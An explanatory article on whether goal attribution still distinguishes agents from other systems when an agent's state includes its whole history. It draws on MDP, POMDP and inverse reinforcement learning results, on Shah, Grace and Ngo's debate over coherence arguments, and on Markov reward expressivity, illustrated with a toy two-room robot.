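# Goal attribution when an agent's state is redefined to include its whole history

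## What does it mean to put an agent's whole history into its state?

Goal attribution means explaining what a system does by naming something it is trying to bring about. People constantly do this with one another, and they also do it with animals and machines, as when they say that a dog wants to go out or that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Decision theory has a mathematical version. A researcher lists the situations a system can be in, gives each one a score, and checks whether the system acts to maximize its total score. If it does, the scores describe a goal that fits the behaviour.

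Goal attribution depends on what the researcher counts as the agent's situation. For a robot, that could be the room it is in now, that room plus a few remembered facts, or everything that has happened since someone switched it on. Counting everything discards no information, but it lets a goal refer to the entire past. Every deterministic behaviour is then the best way of pursuing some goal, so having a goal may no longer distinguish agents from anything else. The problem belongs partly to the mathematics of sequential decisions and partly to the philosophy of mind. It also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because alignment researchers want to test whether a trained system has goals.

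Most of the examples use a toy robot in a world with two rooms, L and R. It starts in L, and at each of ten steps it either stays or moves to the other room. Here are three ways it might behave.

| Robot | Room after each of the ten steps | Steps that end in R | Changes of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler | R R R R R R R R R R | 10 | 1 |
| Patroller | R L R L R L R L R L | 5 | 10 |
| Twitcher | R R L R L L L R R L | 5 | 6 |

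### States, policies and rewards

The robot's *history* is the full sequence of its observations and actions so far. After two steps, the patroller's history is: saw L, moved, saw R, moved, saw L. The *state* is the set of variables that someone describing the system uses to predict what it does next, so it is partly the describer's choice. One person might use only the room, while another might also use the number of steps so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state or history.

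The settler's policy needs two rules, which are to move when in L and stay when in R. The patroller's needs only one, which is to always move. The twitcher moves out of L at step 1 but stays in L at step 6, so its policy must depend on something besides the room, such as the time step. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, call a policy stationary when the action depends only on the state, and nonstationary when the rule may change from one time step to the next. The twitcher has a simple nonstationary policy, a list of ten instructions.

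Goals enter the mathematics as *reward*, a number that comes with each step. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The field relies on an assumption that the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a number over time. For tasks with no natural end, theorists usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, to keep the sum finite. The toy robot stops after ten steps, so its rewards need no such discounting. If it gets 1 point for every step that ends in R, the settler scores 10 and the patroller and the twitcher score 5 each. If it gets 1 point for each change of room instead, the patroller scores 10, the twitcher 6 and the settler 1.

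### The Markov property, and why the whole history always has it

A state has the *Markov property* if, once you know it, also knowing the past would not help you predict the future. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem whose states have this property. Kaelbling and colleagues define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a function R(s, a) giving the expected immediate reward for that action.

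The example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. A search on a high battery leaves the charge high with probability α and low with probability 1 − α. A search on a low battery strands the robot with probability 1 − β. The robot earns 1 point for each can and loses 3 points if it has to be rescued. These numbers don't depend on how the battery came to be low, so the charge is a Markov state.

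If every rescue in this example wore the battery out a little, two robots with the same charge could have different prospects, so the state would have to include the number of rescues as well as the charge. The state must include whatever part of the past makes a difference to the future, which is why the chapter treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state and not on the process.

Taken to its limit, the remedy puts everything in. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, describes an environment by the probability ρ(o | h, a) of the next observation o, given the history h and the latest action a. That allows the environment to depend on its past in any way whatever. One option is then to let the state be the history itself, so that updating the state just means appending the newest action and observation:

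$$H_{t+1} = (H_t, A_t, O_{t+1})$$

The Markov property requires the next state to be independent of the earlier history, given the present state and action. Here the present state already contains the earlier history, so the property holds for every environment. Hidden facts may still affect what happens next, and the probabilities in ρ average over them. Since the history includes everything the agent has observed and done, no further record of its past could improve those probabilities.

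Putting the history into the state also makes every policy a function of the state, since, as Van Roy notes, a policy cannot depend on more than the history. In the toy robot's building, the current room was already a Markov state, because the room and the action together determine the next room. It was inadequate only for predicting the twitcher. If the state is just the room, there are two states and four deterministic stationary policies, and the twitcher follows none of them. Using the history instead gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible states over the robot's ten decisions, and 2^1023 deterministic policies. Each of the 1,024 possible ten-step runs can then be produced by a policy that is a function of the state, including the twitcher's run, even though its movements are unchanged.

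When the state is the whole history, no state occurs twice in a run, so an agent that learns separately about each state can never reuse what it has learned. Designers therefore look for summaries of the history. Van Roy gives the example of a service station where an agent chooses between a fast and a slow mode. Each arriving customer pays $1, and the fast mode costs 50 cents per time step while it is serving someone. Long waits in the past may have hurt the station's reputation and reduced today's arrivals, so a strictly Markov state might have to include those waits. The agent can instead use a single number, the length of the queue, as its state, and its choices may still be effective even if they aren't optimal.

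### When a belief can stand in for the history

Often an agent cannot observe the true state directly. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, models this by adding to an MDP a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The latest observation may not be enough to identify the state, since different states can produce the same observation. The agent could therefore keep its whole history, or it could keep a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states.

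Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical. An attempt to go east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and at either end a wall can keep it where it is. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to go east. Before it looks around, the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out square 3. Rescaling what is left so that it sums to 1 gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. A second attempt to go east, again with no goal in sight, gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent is now probably at the eastern end. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

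$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Here b is the old belief and b′ is the new one. The agent doesn't need to remember that it tried to go east twice, because the four numbers in its belief contain everything those attempts revealed about its position. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. If the agent has the correct belief, it can't learn more about where it is or increase its expected reward by using further data about the past. The POMDP therefore becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs.

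The belief is a function of the history, and *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) defines it that way, computing it step by step from the starting distribution. But the computation requires T and O, that is, a correct model of the corridor. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) deals with learners that have no such model. Those learners use the history itself as their state, and using the belief instead is a special case of the same construction.

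A second limit, which matters more for goals, is that what a belief can leave out about the past depends on the goal. The four numbers are enough in the corridor because the reward depends only on where the agent is and what it does. If the agent were instead rewarded for having visited every square, the four numbers would not be enough, because a belief about the present square doesn't record which squares the agent has visited. The hidden state would have to include the list of visited squares, and the belief would have to be redefined over that larger state.

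### Three different redefinitions

"Putting the history into the state" can mean any of three changes, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

The proposal may be to widen the *domain of the goal*, meaning the facts a goal can depend on. A point for being in R depends on the present room, a point for changing rooms depends on the last two rooms, and a point for being in R after exactly four earlier visits to L depends on the whole history. Van Roy says a reward could in principle be an arbitrary function of the history, although computing it becomes impractical as the history grows. Widening the domain gives the observer more possible goals to attribute to the robot without changing the robot's parts or memory.

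The proposal may instead be to enlarge the system's internal state, which is physical. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, model a system as a stochastic Moore machine, a device whose internal state changes, possibly at random, with each input, and whose output depends only on that state. An observer attributes beliefs to the machine through an *interpretation map*, a function from its states to probability distributions over hidden states. If the machine's current state stands for a certain belief, its next state must stand for that belief after a Bayesian update on the input in between. To attribute a goal as well, the observer needs a POMDP in which the machine's outputs are optimal given those beliefs.

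"State" can mean either the machine's own configuration, which is its internal state, or the hidden state that its supposed beliefs are about. The hidden state and the reward are parts of the interpretation and need not exist in the world, and the machine never receives the reward. Enlarging the toy robot's internal state would mean, for example, adding a log of every room it has entered. The interpretation map may send many internal states to the same belief, so an observer can ignore the log if it doesn't affect what the robot does.

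The remaining possibility is to move the line between agent and environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the rule of thumb that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors. The chapter also allows the line to be drawn in different places for different purposes. A driver's actions could be defined as pressures on the pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to go.

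Such choices can change the mathematics without changing the behaviour. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that plays arcade games and shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The program runs identically whether the shrinking counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. But the two descriptions generally have different optimal value functions, which give the best expected total reward available after each action in each state. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and a single available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The values are 1 and 0 if the boundary is drawn so that the agent's input distinguishes the two situations, but if the environment removes the difference first, there is only one situation, with a value of 0.5.

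The three changes can occur separately. Suppose the toy robot marks each of its visits on a whiteboard in room L. The robot has no memory if we count the board as furniture, but the same marks become internal state if we count the board as part of the robot. This changes the robot's state without installing a log or widening its goal. A robot with no board and no log could still have a goal about its whole past, though it would be unable to tell how it was doing. A robot could also have a complete log but no use for it, because its only goal is to be in R.

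### Preservation and discrimination

The *intentional stance*, which the philosopher Dennett set out in *True Believers* (1981), is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The test of an attribution is how well it predicts. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that the strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Biehl and Virgo instead assume full knowledge of the physical dynamics and ask whether an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with them. If a newly installed log changes nothing in the robot's behaviour, a follower of Dennett has no reason to revise a prediction, but Biehl and Virgo would have to check the interpretation map again.

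Under either standard, asking whether goal attribution survives a change in what counts as the state can mean two things. *Preservation* means that a goal correctly attributed under the old description can still be attributed under the new one. For example, an observer may attribute to the settler the goal of being in R. When the history becomes the state, the observer can keep the old score sheet by reading only the last room in the history. The settler still earns 10, the most any ten-step run can earn, so this attribution carries over.

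*Discrimination* means that some systems still count as lacking goals under the new description. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, show how easily it can fail. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also cite an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. This holds even when the state is a single room, so discrimination is already at risk if ties count as success. Histories pose a more serious problem because a goal about the whole past can make one particular behaviour strictly better than all the others. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every deterministic system has such a *trivial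 goal*, which is to do exactly what it does anyway. Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer needs some further principle to say which goals are meaningful, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Their examples don't require the choice to be arbitrary, since some principles may predict far better than others.

Even if the settler keeps its old goal, the word "goal" no longer distinguishes between systems if every system acquires a trivial one. Conversely, suppose a fuller description of the settler's internal state shows that its wheels jammed after the first step. The goal of being in R no longer explains why the settler stayed there, so we stop attributing that goal to it, but we can still distinguish robots with goals from robots without them.

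On the two score sheets tried so far, the settler comes first on one, the patroller on the other, and the twitcher on neither. Once the score may depend on the whole history, there is also a sheet on which the twitcher comes first. The ten letters in the twitcher's row of the table could have come from tossing a coin at every step or from keeping to a delivery timetable, so we can't tell from them whether it has a goal.

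## Does every behaviour serve some goal once goals may refer to the whole past?

It does if the behaviour is deterministic and any way of scoring a history counts as a goal. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for the score sheet in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any deterministic policy, and let h be the history so far and a the next action. The score, or utility, is

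$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On this sheet, the twitcher earns a point for moving at step 1, a point for staying at step 2, and so on up to step 10. A robot that does anything else scores less. Writing the sheet doesn't require knowing what the twitcher is for, because the sheet is a copy of the twitcher's policy.

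In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had already used a similar construction to show that some reward function exists for whatever behaviour a user wants from an AI system. The agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H, the set of all acceptable histories. Provided H isn't empty, every optimal policy then produces acceptable behaviour. This flexibility is useful to an engineer, although Leike and colleagues add that a system may not be able to learn such a reward function from a reasonable amount of data. It also makes it harder for an observer to find out whether a system has a goal.

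Shah's recipe needs a correction, which a commenter on the post supplied. Under the original recipe, a robot that departs from the policy misses only that step's point and can start earning points again at the next step. Departing can therefore raise its total if some actions end the run. Suppose a policy sends the toy robot down an open stairwell at step 3, which destroys it. Following the policy earns 3 points. A robot that avoids the stairwell misses the point for step 3, but it can earn seven more by obeying the policy from then on, as long as the policy doesn't send it back to the stairs. Its total is 9, so the policy is not optimal under its own scoring rule. The correction makes one deviation forfeit all later points. Avoiding the stairwell then earns 2 points, fewer than the 3 for following the policy. Shah replied that the post had assumed an endless run, which a deviation can't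 make longer. The ordinary toy robot doesn't need the correction either, since its runs always last ten steps.

### Two runs or all 1,024

The count below shows how many of the two-room robot's 1,024 possible runs are each strictly better than all the others under some reward. It is not from a published source, but it is short enough to check by hand.

The answer is 2 if the reward depends only on the room in which a step ends. When R is worth more than L, the settler's run is best. When L is worth more, staying in L throughout is best. When the rooms are worth the same, all 1,024 runs tie. No choice of the two numbers makes the patroller's or the twitcher's run the single best. The answer is 1,024 if the reward may depend on the whole history, because Shah's recipe works for every run.

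The recipe works here with far less than the whole history. Suppose the state is the room plus a clock that shows the number of steps so far. The twitcher's goal can then be a timetable that gives one point for being in R at each of steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9, and one point for being in L at each of the other five. The twitcher scores 10, and every other run scores 9 or less because it is in the wrong room at least once. Any run can have its own timetable, so the count is again 1,024. The clock doesn't record where the robot has been, so at its ten decisions the robot can face only 19 combinations of room and time, compared with 1,023 histories.

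If the state includes the clock or the whole history, no state occurs twice in a run, so the reward can value room R differently at each step. A reward that depends only on the room has to value R equally at step 1 and at step 7, so it can't favour a robot that is in R at one of those steps and in L at the other.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes this point about the real world in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Imagine a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the city matters, the traveller has spent $150 to end up in the same state, which looks like a mistake. But the traveller is now slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip, so this is strictly a new state, which the traveller might value at more than $150. If the present state of the world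 includes every such detail, limiting goals to the present state excludes nothing. We normally ignore these details, but Ngo observes that no theorem about rational choice requires an agent to ignore them too. The observer therefore has to choose which details a goal may refer to, and defend that choice.

A clock is enough in the toy building only because nothing unpredictable happens there. Suppose a lamp flashes at random at step 1, and a robot goes to R at step 4 if it saw the flash and to L if it didn't. The room and the time at step 4 don't show whether the lamp flashed, so no timetable can strictly favour both responses, but a reward that depends on the history can.

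### Uniquely optimal means deterministic

In the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general result that covers systems with unpredictable inputs. They describe a system purely by its policy and connect it to a *teleo-environment*, which is an environment with a goal built in. At each step the environment sends the system an observation and produces a signal of success or no success, which the system doesn't see. The goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when the policy is deterministic.

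One half of the proof shows that a policy with any randomness in it can't be uniquely optimal. Take a robot that tosses a fair coin to decide its first move and is deterministic after that. It is an equal mixture of two robots, one that always begins by moving and one that always begins by staying. In general, a random policy π can be split into two different policies π₁ and π₂, with weights α and 1 − α, and its probability of success S in an environment ε is the weighted average of theirs:

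$$S(\pi,\varepsilon) = \alpha\, S(\pi_1,\varepsilon) + (1-\alpha)\, S(\pi_2,\varepsilon)$$

An average can't be higher than both of its numbers, so at least one of the two policies does at least as well as π, and π isn't the only best policy.

For the other half, McGregor and colleagues build a test around any given deterministic policy. At every step, the environment sends a random observation and produces success with probability 3/4. If the system ever does something the policy would not, the environment switches permanently to a condition they call "doom", in which success never occurs. A system that follows the policy gets unlimited chances, so it succeeds with probability 1. Any other system runs some risk of entering doom before its first success, and even a tiny risk is enough to make the policy uniquely optimal. For example, a robot that goes wrong only at its sixth action has had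 six chances by then, so it fails with probability (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096.

The test uses random observations so that it covers every situation the system could face. It never makes success certain at any single step, because a system that was sure to have succeeded already could then act in any way and still meet the goal.

The resulting interpretation is bizarre. In the twitcher's case, the robot is taken to believe that the rooms it sees come up at random, whatever it does, and that one wrong move will ruin everything forever. The theorem permits this because the observer may choose the system's beliefs along with its goal, and the beliefs needn't be true. Shah's recipe doesn't depend on that freedom, because it changes only the score and leaves the world as it is.

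McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". One might have expected agents to show some special feature in their behaviour, so that an observer could test whether a system is an agent by watching what it does. If being an agent means being optimal for some goal, no such feature exists among deterministic systems. More observation wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The only thing that unique optimality detects is whether a system behaves randomly, and that is a poor test for goals. A clockwork toy passes it, while a skilled poker player who sometimes bluffs at random fails. (The theorem compares a policy with all others. Restricting the comparison to policies with limited memory can change the result.)

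The theorem shows that a goal always exists, but gives no reason to think that the goal helps explain the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They consider it a limitation that their framework can't rank one attribution above another, though an observer could still rank goals by some further principle, such as simplicity.

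### The reward of zero

The old result that a reward of zero fits any behaviour comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and identified its central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions fits any observed policy.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem behind this. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, let P_π contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π, and let P_a contain the same probabilities if the agent takes action a. With a discount factor γ, the policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

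$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product of the last two factors is the value of each state to an agent that follows π. The inequality means that the policy's own action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for every policy. It also holds for every policy if R is any other constant. An agent that gets 5 points whatever happens has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every policy is optimal.

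Further experiments can't rule out the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh consider an observer who can place the agent in one environment after another. By choosing the right environments, the observer can rule out rival explanations until only one reward function is left, apart from differences in units. But no experiment can rule out a reward of zero, because an agent that is indifferent to everything could happen to behave just like one that has a goal. Amin and Singh therefore stipulate that their method must find the right reward if the agent cares about something, and may give any answer if it doesn't.

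Not counting ties excludes the zero reward, since it makes all runs tie. This is why the count for the toy robot required a run that beats all others.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some reward on states and actions, and that if the policy is deterministic, the reward can make it the only optimal one. The reward only has to penalise, in each state, the actions that the policy never takes there. If the state is the room, this result covers the patroller but not the twitcher, whose choices depend on more than the room. Redefining the state as the whole history extends the result to the twitcher.

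### Is maximising something the same as having a goal?

Shah was criticising an argument that advanced AI would pursue goals, possibly in ways that harm us. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to *coherence arguments*, anyone who doesn't choose as though maximising expected utility is following a strategy that is sure to do worse than an available alternative in some situation, and never better. A very intelligent machine would presumably avoid such losses, so some people concluded that it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals. Shah's reply has four steps.

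1. Every behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, if utility may depend on the whole history.
2. Some behaviour isn't directed at any goal.
3. So a system can maximise a utility function without having a goal.
4. Coherence arguments show at most that an intelligent system maximises some utility function, so they don't show that it has a goal.

The first premise follows from the score sheet above, or from the reward of zero if the behaviour is random. The second rests on Shah's examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that looks up each action in a randomly generated table. None of them seems to want anything. Shah admits that this judgement rests on "fuzzy intuitions" and not on a definition.

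Someone could therefore reject the second premise and insist that the twitching robot does have a goal, which is to twitch in exactly that way. This is consistent, but the argument about AI still fails. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021), reconstructing Shah's case, explains that not every behaviour is dangerous, so a concept of goal that fits every behaviour can't imply danger. If everything that maximises something counts as having a goal, you can't infer anything about what a machine will do from the fact that it has one.

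Another response is to accept the conclusion and look for a stricter test. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system has a goal when treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it, which is close to Dennett's standard. It is easier to predict a chess program by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code. For the twitching robot, "it twitches again" is as accurate as a utility function over histories and much simpler. Shah objected that many people can best predict their laptop by imagining it wants something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This objection shows that the test depends on what the observer knows, but not that every system would pass it, as every system passes the test of "maximises something".

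### Grace's reply and Ngo's

Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people assume. It is about what follows logically, but in practice what matters is what is likely. Coherence arguments may leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more common than others. They also apply to a system's actual preferences and beliefs, not to whichever ones an observer can invent to fit its behaviour.

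In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week for added morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for something it could have had for $5. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the program has separate preferences for a membership, a better membership and money, and weighs them differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and both it and its builders have a reason to change how it works.

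The same reasoning applies to the twitcher. Suppose it contains two controllers that take turns controlling the motor, one favouring L and the other R, and that both also favour saving battery power. The twitcher's run has five steps in each room and six changes of room. Staying in L for five steps and then in R for five would give each controller the same amount of time with only one change. If the robot can detect this and rewire itself, we should expect its later runs to look different. A twitcher following a delivery timetable has no such reason to change, even if its first run was identical. The two explanations therefore predict different later runs, which an observer would miss by concluding only that "every run maximises something".

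Grace expects that systems which reform themselves in this way will usually end up with a more consistent version of the goals they already had, and rarely with a goal like performing one exact series of twitches. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It will then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively. Grace calls these guesses, and the strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown. Humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Shah and Grace turned out to agree that a system with nothing like preferences may not be under any such pressure. Coherence can explain how weak or conflicting goals become stronger, but not how a system without goals acquires its first.

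Ngo replied to Grace that the main difficulty remained. Shah had shown that maximising utility is the wrong notion of a goal if behaviour alone determines the utility function. Grace appeals instead to preferences inside the system, but doesn't say what makes something inside a system a preference. The closest Grace comes to a definition is a footnote about a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health, but a doctor would learn nothing about livers by trying to design an artificial one with as many health points as possible.

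This objection challenges the description of the two controllers but doesn't refute the prediction about them, which could be checked by watching the robot for longer. The controllers are circuits that drive a motor, and saying that one of them "favours R" attributes a goal to a part of the robot. If Shah's recipe works for the whole robot, it works for each circuit too.

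## Which facts about the past may a goal refer to?

Shah's score sheet works for every behaviour because it may refer to the whole past. An obvious repair is to allow only goals about how things are or how they end up. A chess player, for example, wants to reach a won position and mostly doesn't care which moves lead there. Under this restriction some behaviour fits no goal, so goal attribution again distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. But the restriction also excludes the goals people have about the past.

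### Goals about the final state

Suppose the goal depends only on which room the robot is in after step 10. The settler ends in R, while the patroller and the twitcher end in L. If L is worth more than R, the twitcher's run and the 511 others that end in L are all optimal. The observer therefore learns almost nothing from a single run.

Interfering with the robot is more informative. Just before step 10, someone picks it up and puts it down in one room or the other. The settler ends in R either way. The patroller always moves, so it goes to R if it was put in L, and to L if it was put in R. It could have ended in either room both times, yet it chose R once and L once. Both choices can be best only if the rooms are worth the same, and then every policy is equally good. The twitcher follows a list of ten instructions whose last item is "move", so it fails in the same way. (If it followed a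 timetable of rooms instead, it would go to L from either room and pass.)

A *toy coherence theorem* extends this reasoning to any number of states. It assumes that nothing happens by chance, that the process ends at a fixed time T, and that only the state at time T has value. An earlier state is then worth as much as the best final state still reachable from it:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V_{t+1}(s')$$

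A policy is optimal if and only if it always goes to a next state with the highest such value. Suppose two states at the same time step both offer a choice between A and B, and the policy picks A in one and B in the other. For the policy to be optimal, A and B must have the same value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. These equalities form chains, because if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. If the chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise, an observer can group the connected final states, rank the groups by the policy's choices between them, and use the ranks as values that make the policy optimal. The ranking can't be circular, because any groups that formed a circle would already have been merged into one.

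This test can rule out some policies, but only because it bans rewards along the way. If each step may have its own reward, Shah's construction works again, and every policy is optimal for some reward function. The proof also fails when the agent is uncertain about its present state, as in a POMDP.

The test can also be too lenient. A robot passes if it twitches for nine steps and then always ends in R, because either room is one step away and the early steps make no difference. They would matter in a building with long corridors. If the final state records the past, for example in marks on a whiteboard, the observer can favour any run, as with Ngo's traveller.

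### Promises, turns and patrols

If goals may refer only to the present or the final state, people cannot have some of the goals they appear to have. For example, someone who promised yesterday to feed a neighbour's hungry cat has a reason to feed it that someone who made no promise lacks, though the cat is equally hungry in both cases. A parent who wants two children to take turns on a swing needs to know who went last. A night watchman wants to have checked each room recently.

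The patroller's goal gives a point for every change of room, so it refers only to the last two rooms. The patroller's run scores strictly higher than any other, because every other run includes at least one step without a change.

A reward on the last two rooms can depend only on how often the robot makes each of four kinds of step: L to L, L to R, R to L and R to R. Most runs make the same steps as some other run in a different order, so the two always tie. Extending the earlier count shows that 5 of the 1,024 runs can be strictly best under some reward of this kind, and the twitcher's run isn't one of them. The five are the settler's run, the patroller's run, and three others: staying in L throughout, staying in L until a final move to R, and going straight to R and returning only at step 10.

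A reward on the last three rooms can't single out the twitcher's run either, because the run R L R R L L L R R L contains the same three-room stretches equally often and so always earns the same total. A reward on the last four rooms can. If the robot is assumed to have stood in L for some time before it started, then whenever the twitcher has been in the same three rooms in the same order, it goes to the same room next. For example, it goes to R after L L L at both step 1 and step 8. Seven of these four-room patterns cover its whole run, and a reward of 1 for each step that completes one of them gives the twitcher 10 points and any other run at most 9. The line between the two robots therefore falls between a memory of three rooms and a memory of four, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer drawing it there.

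### Which goals a Markov reward can express

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the restriction. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step and *non-Markovian* if it depends on anything older. In many definitions, the latest step includes the old state, the action and the new state. Under those definitions, the patroller's point for changing rooms is already Markov.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. They begin with the four standard axioms of expected utility:

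- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third option into both A and B doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

When the options are whole histories, these axioms already guarantee that a reward exists. The reward for a step t after a history h is the amount t adds to the history's utility u, which is u(h followed by t) − u(h). But calculating that reward can require remembering all of h.

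For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before each of two histories, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

Under a Markov reward, an earlier step can shrink or remove the preference between A and B, but can't reverse it. Debts and promises do reverse preferences. Let A be handing a neighbour $20 and B be keeping the money. Someone who owes nothing prefers B, but an honest person who earlier borrowed $20 from that neighbour prefers A. No Markov reward can express the honest person's preferences if the state leaves out the debt. Adding one fact to the state, whether the debt is still unpaid, solves the problem.

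The fifth axiom also explains some examples that Abel, Dabney and colleagues had found a year earlier in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer who can convey a task to a learner only through a Markov reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that some tasks cannot be conveyed this way. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do.

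A smaller example has the same structure as one of theirs. Bob, a robot, passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants him to press one of each colour, in either order. Suppose her reward depends only on the current room and button. If red-then-blue and blue-then-red are both optimal, then either button is a best choice in each room, so pressing red twice is also optimal. To rule that out, Bob would have to remember the first colour, and Alice's reward would have to depend on it.

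Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a Markov reward exists for a given task, and finds one if it does. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

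These results are consistent with the finding that every deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for some Markov reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the question of whether such a reward exists "rather trivial". They ask instead whether a reward can rank all policies correctly, including bad ones, since a learner will often end up with a policy that isn't the best. This is a much harder requirement to meet. Suppose a parent hands out treats one at a time and wants the child who gets fewer to have as many as possible. The right choice now may depend on how many treats each child has already had, so a reward that ignores the past can't express the goal. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several separate rewards only as a weighted sum, which would let a second treat for one child make up for the other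 child getting none.

A ranking of policies therefore contains more information than the best policy alone. But a robot's ordinary behaviour shows an observer only what it ranks first. To learn about the rest, the observer has to block the robot's first choice and see what it does instead.

### Adding only the memory a goal needs

Engineers who want a robot to pursue a goal about the past can use a *reward machine*, which keeps track of the relevant part of the history. They rarely give the robot the whole history as its state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for changing state when certain events occur, and a rule that sets the reward in each state.

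In one example of a reward machine, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and switches to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. In u₁, reaching the office earns 1 point and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no points. The same step into the office earns a point only if the robot has coffee, so the reward is non-Markovian if the state is only the robot's position. It becomes Markovian if the state also includes whether the machine is in u₀ or u₁. For a patrol of four locations in a fixed order, four machine states are enough to track which location comes next.

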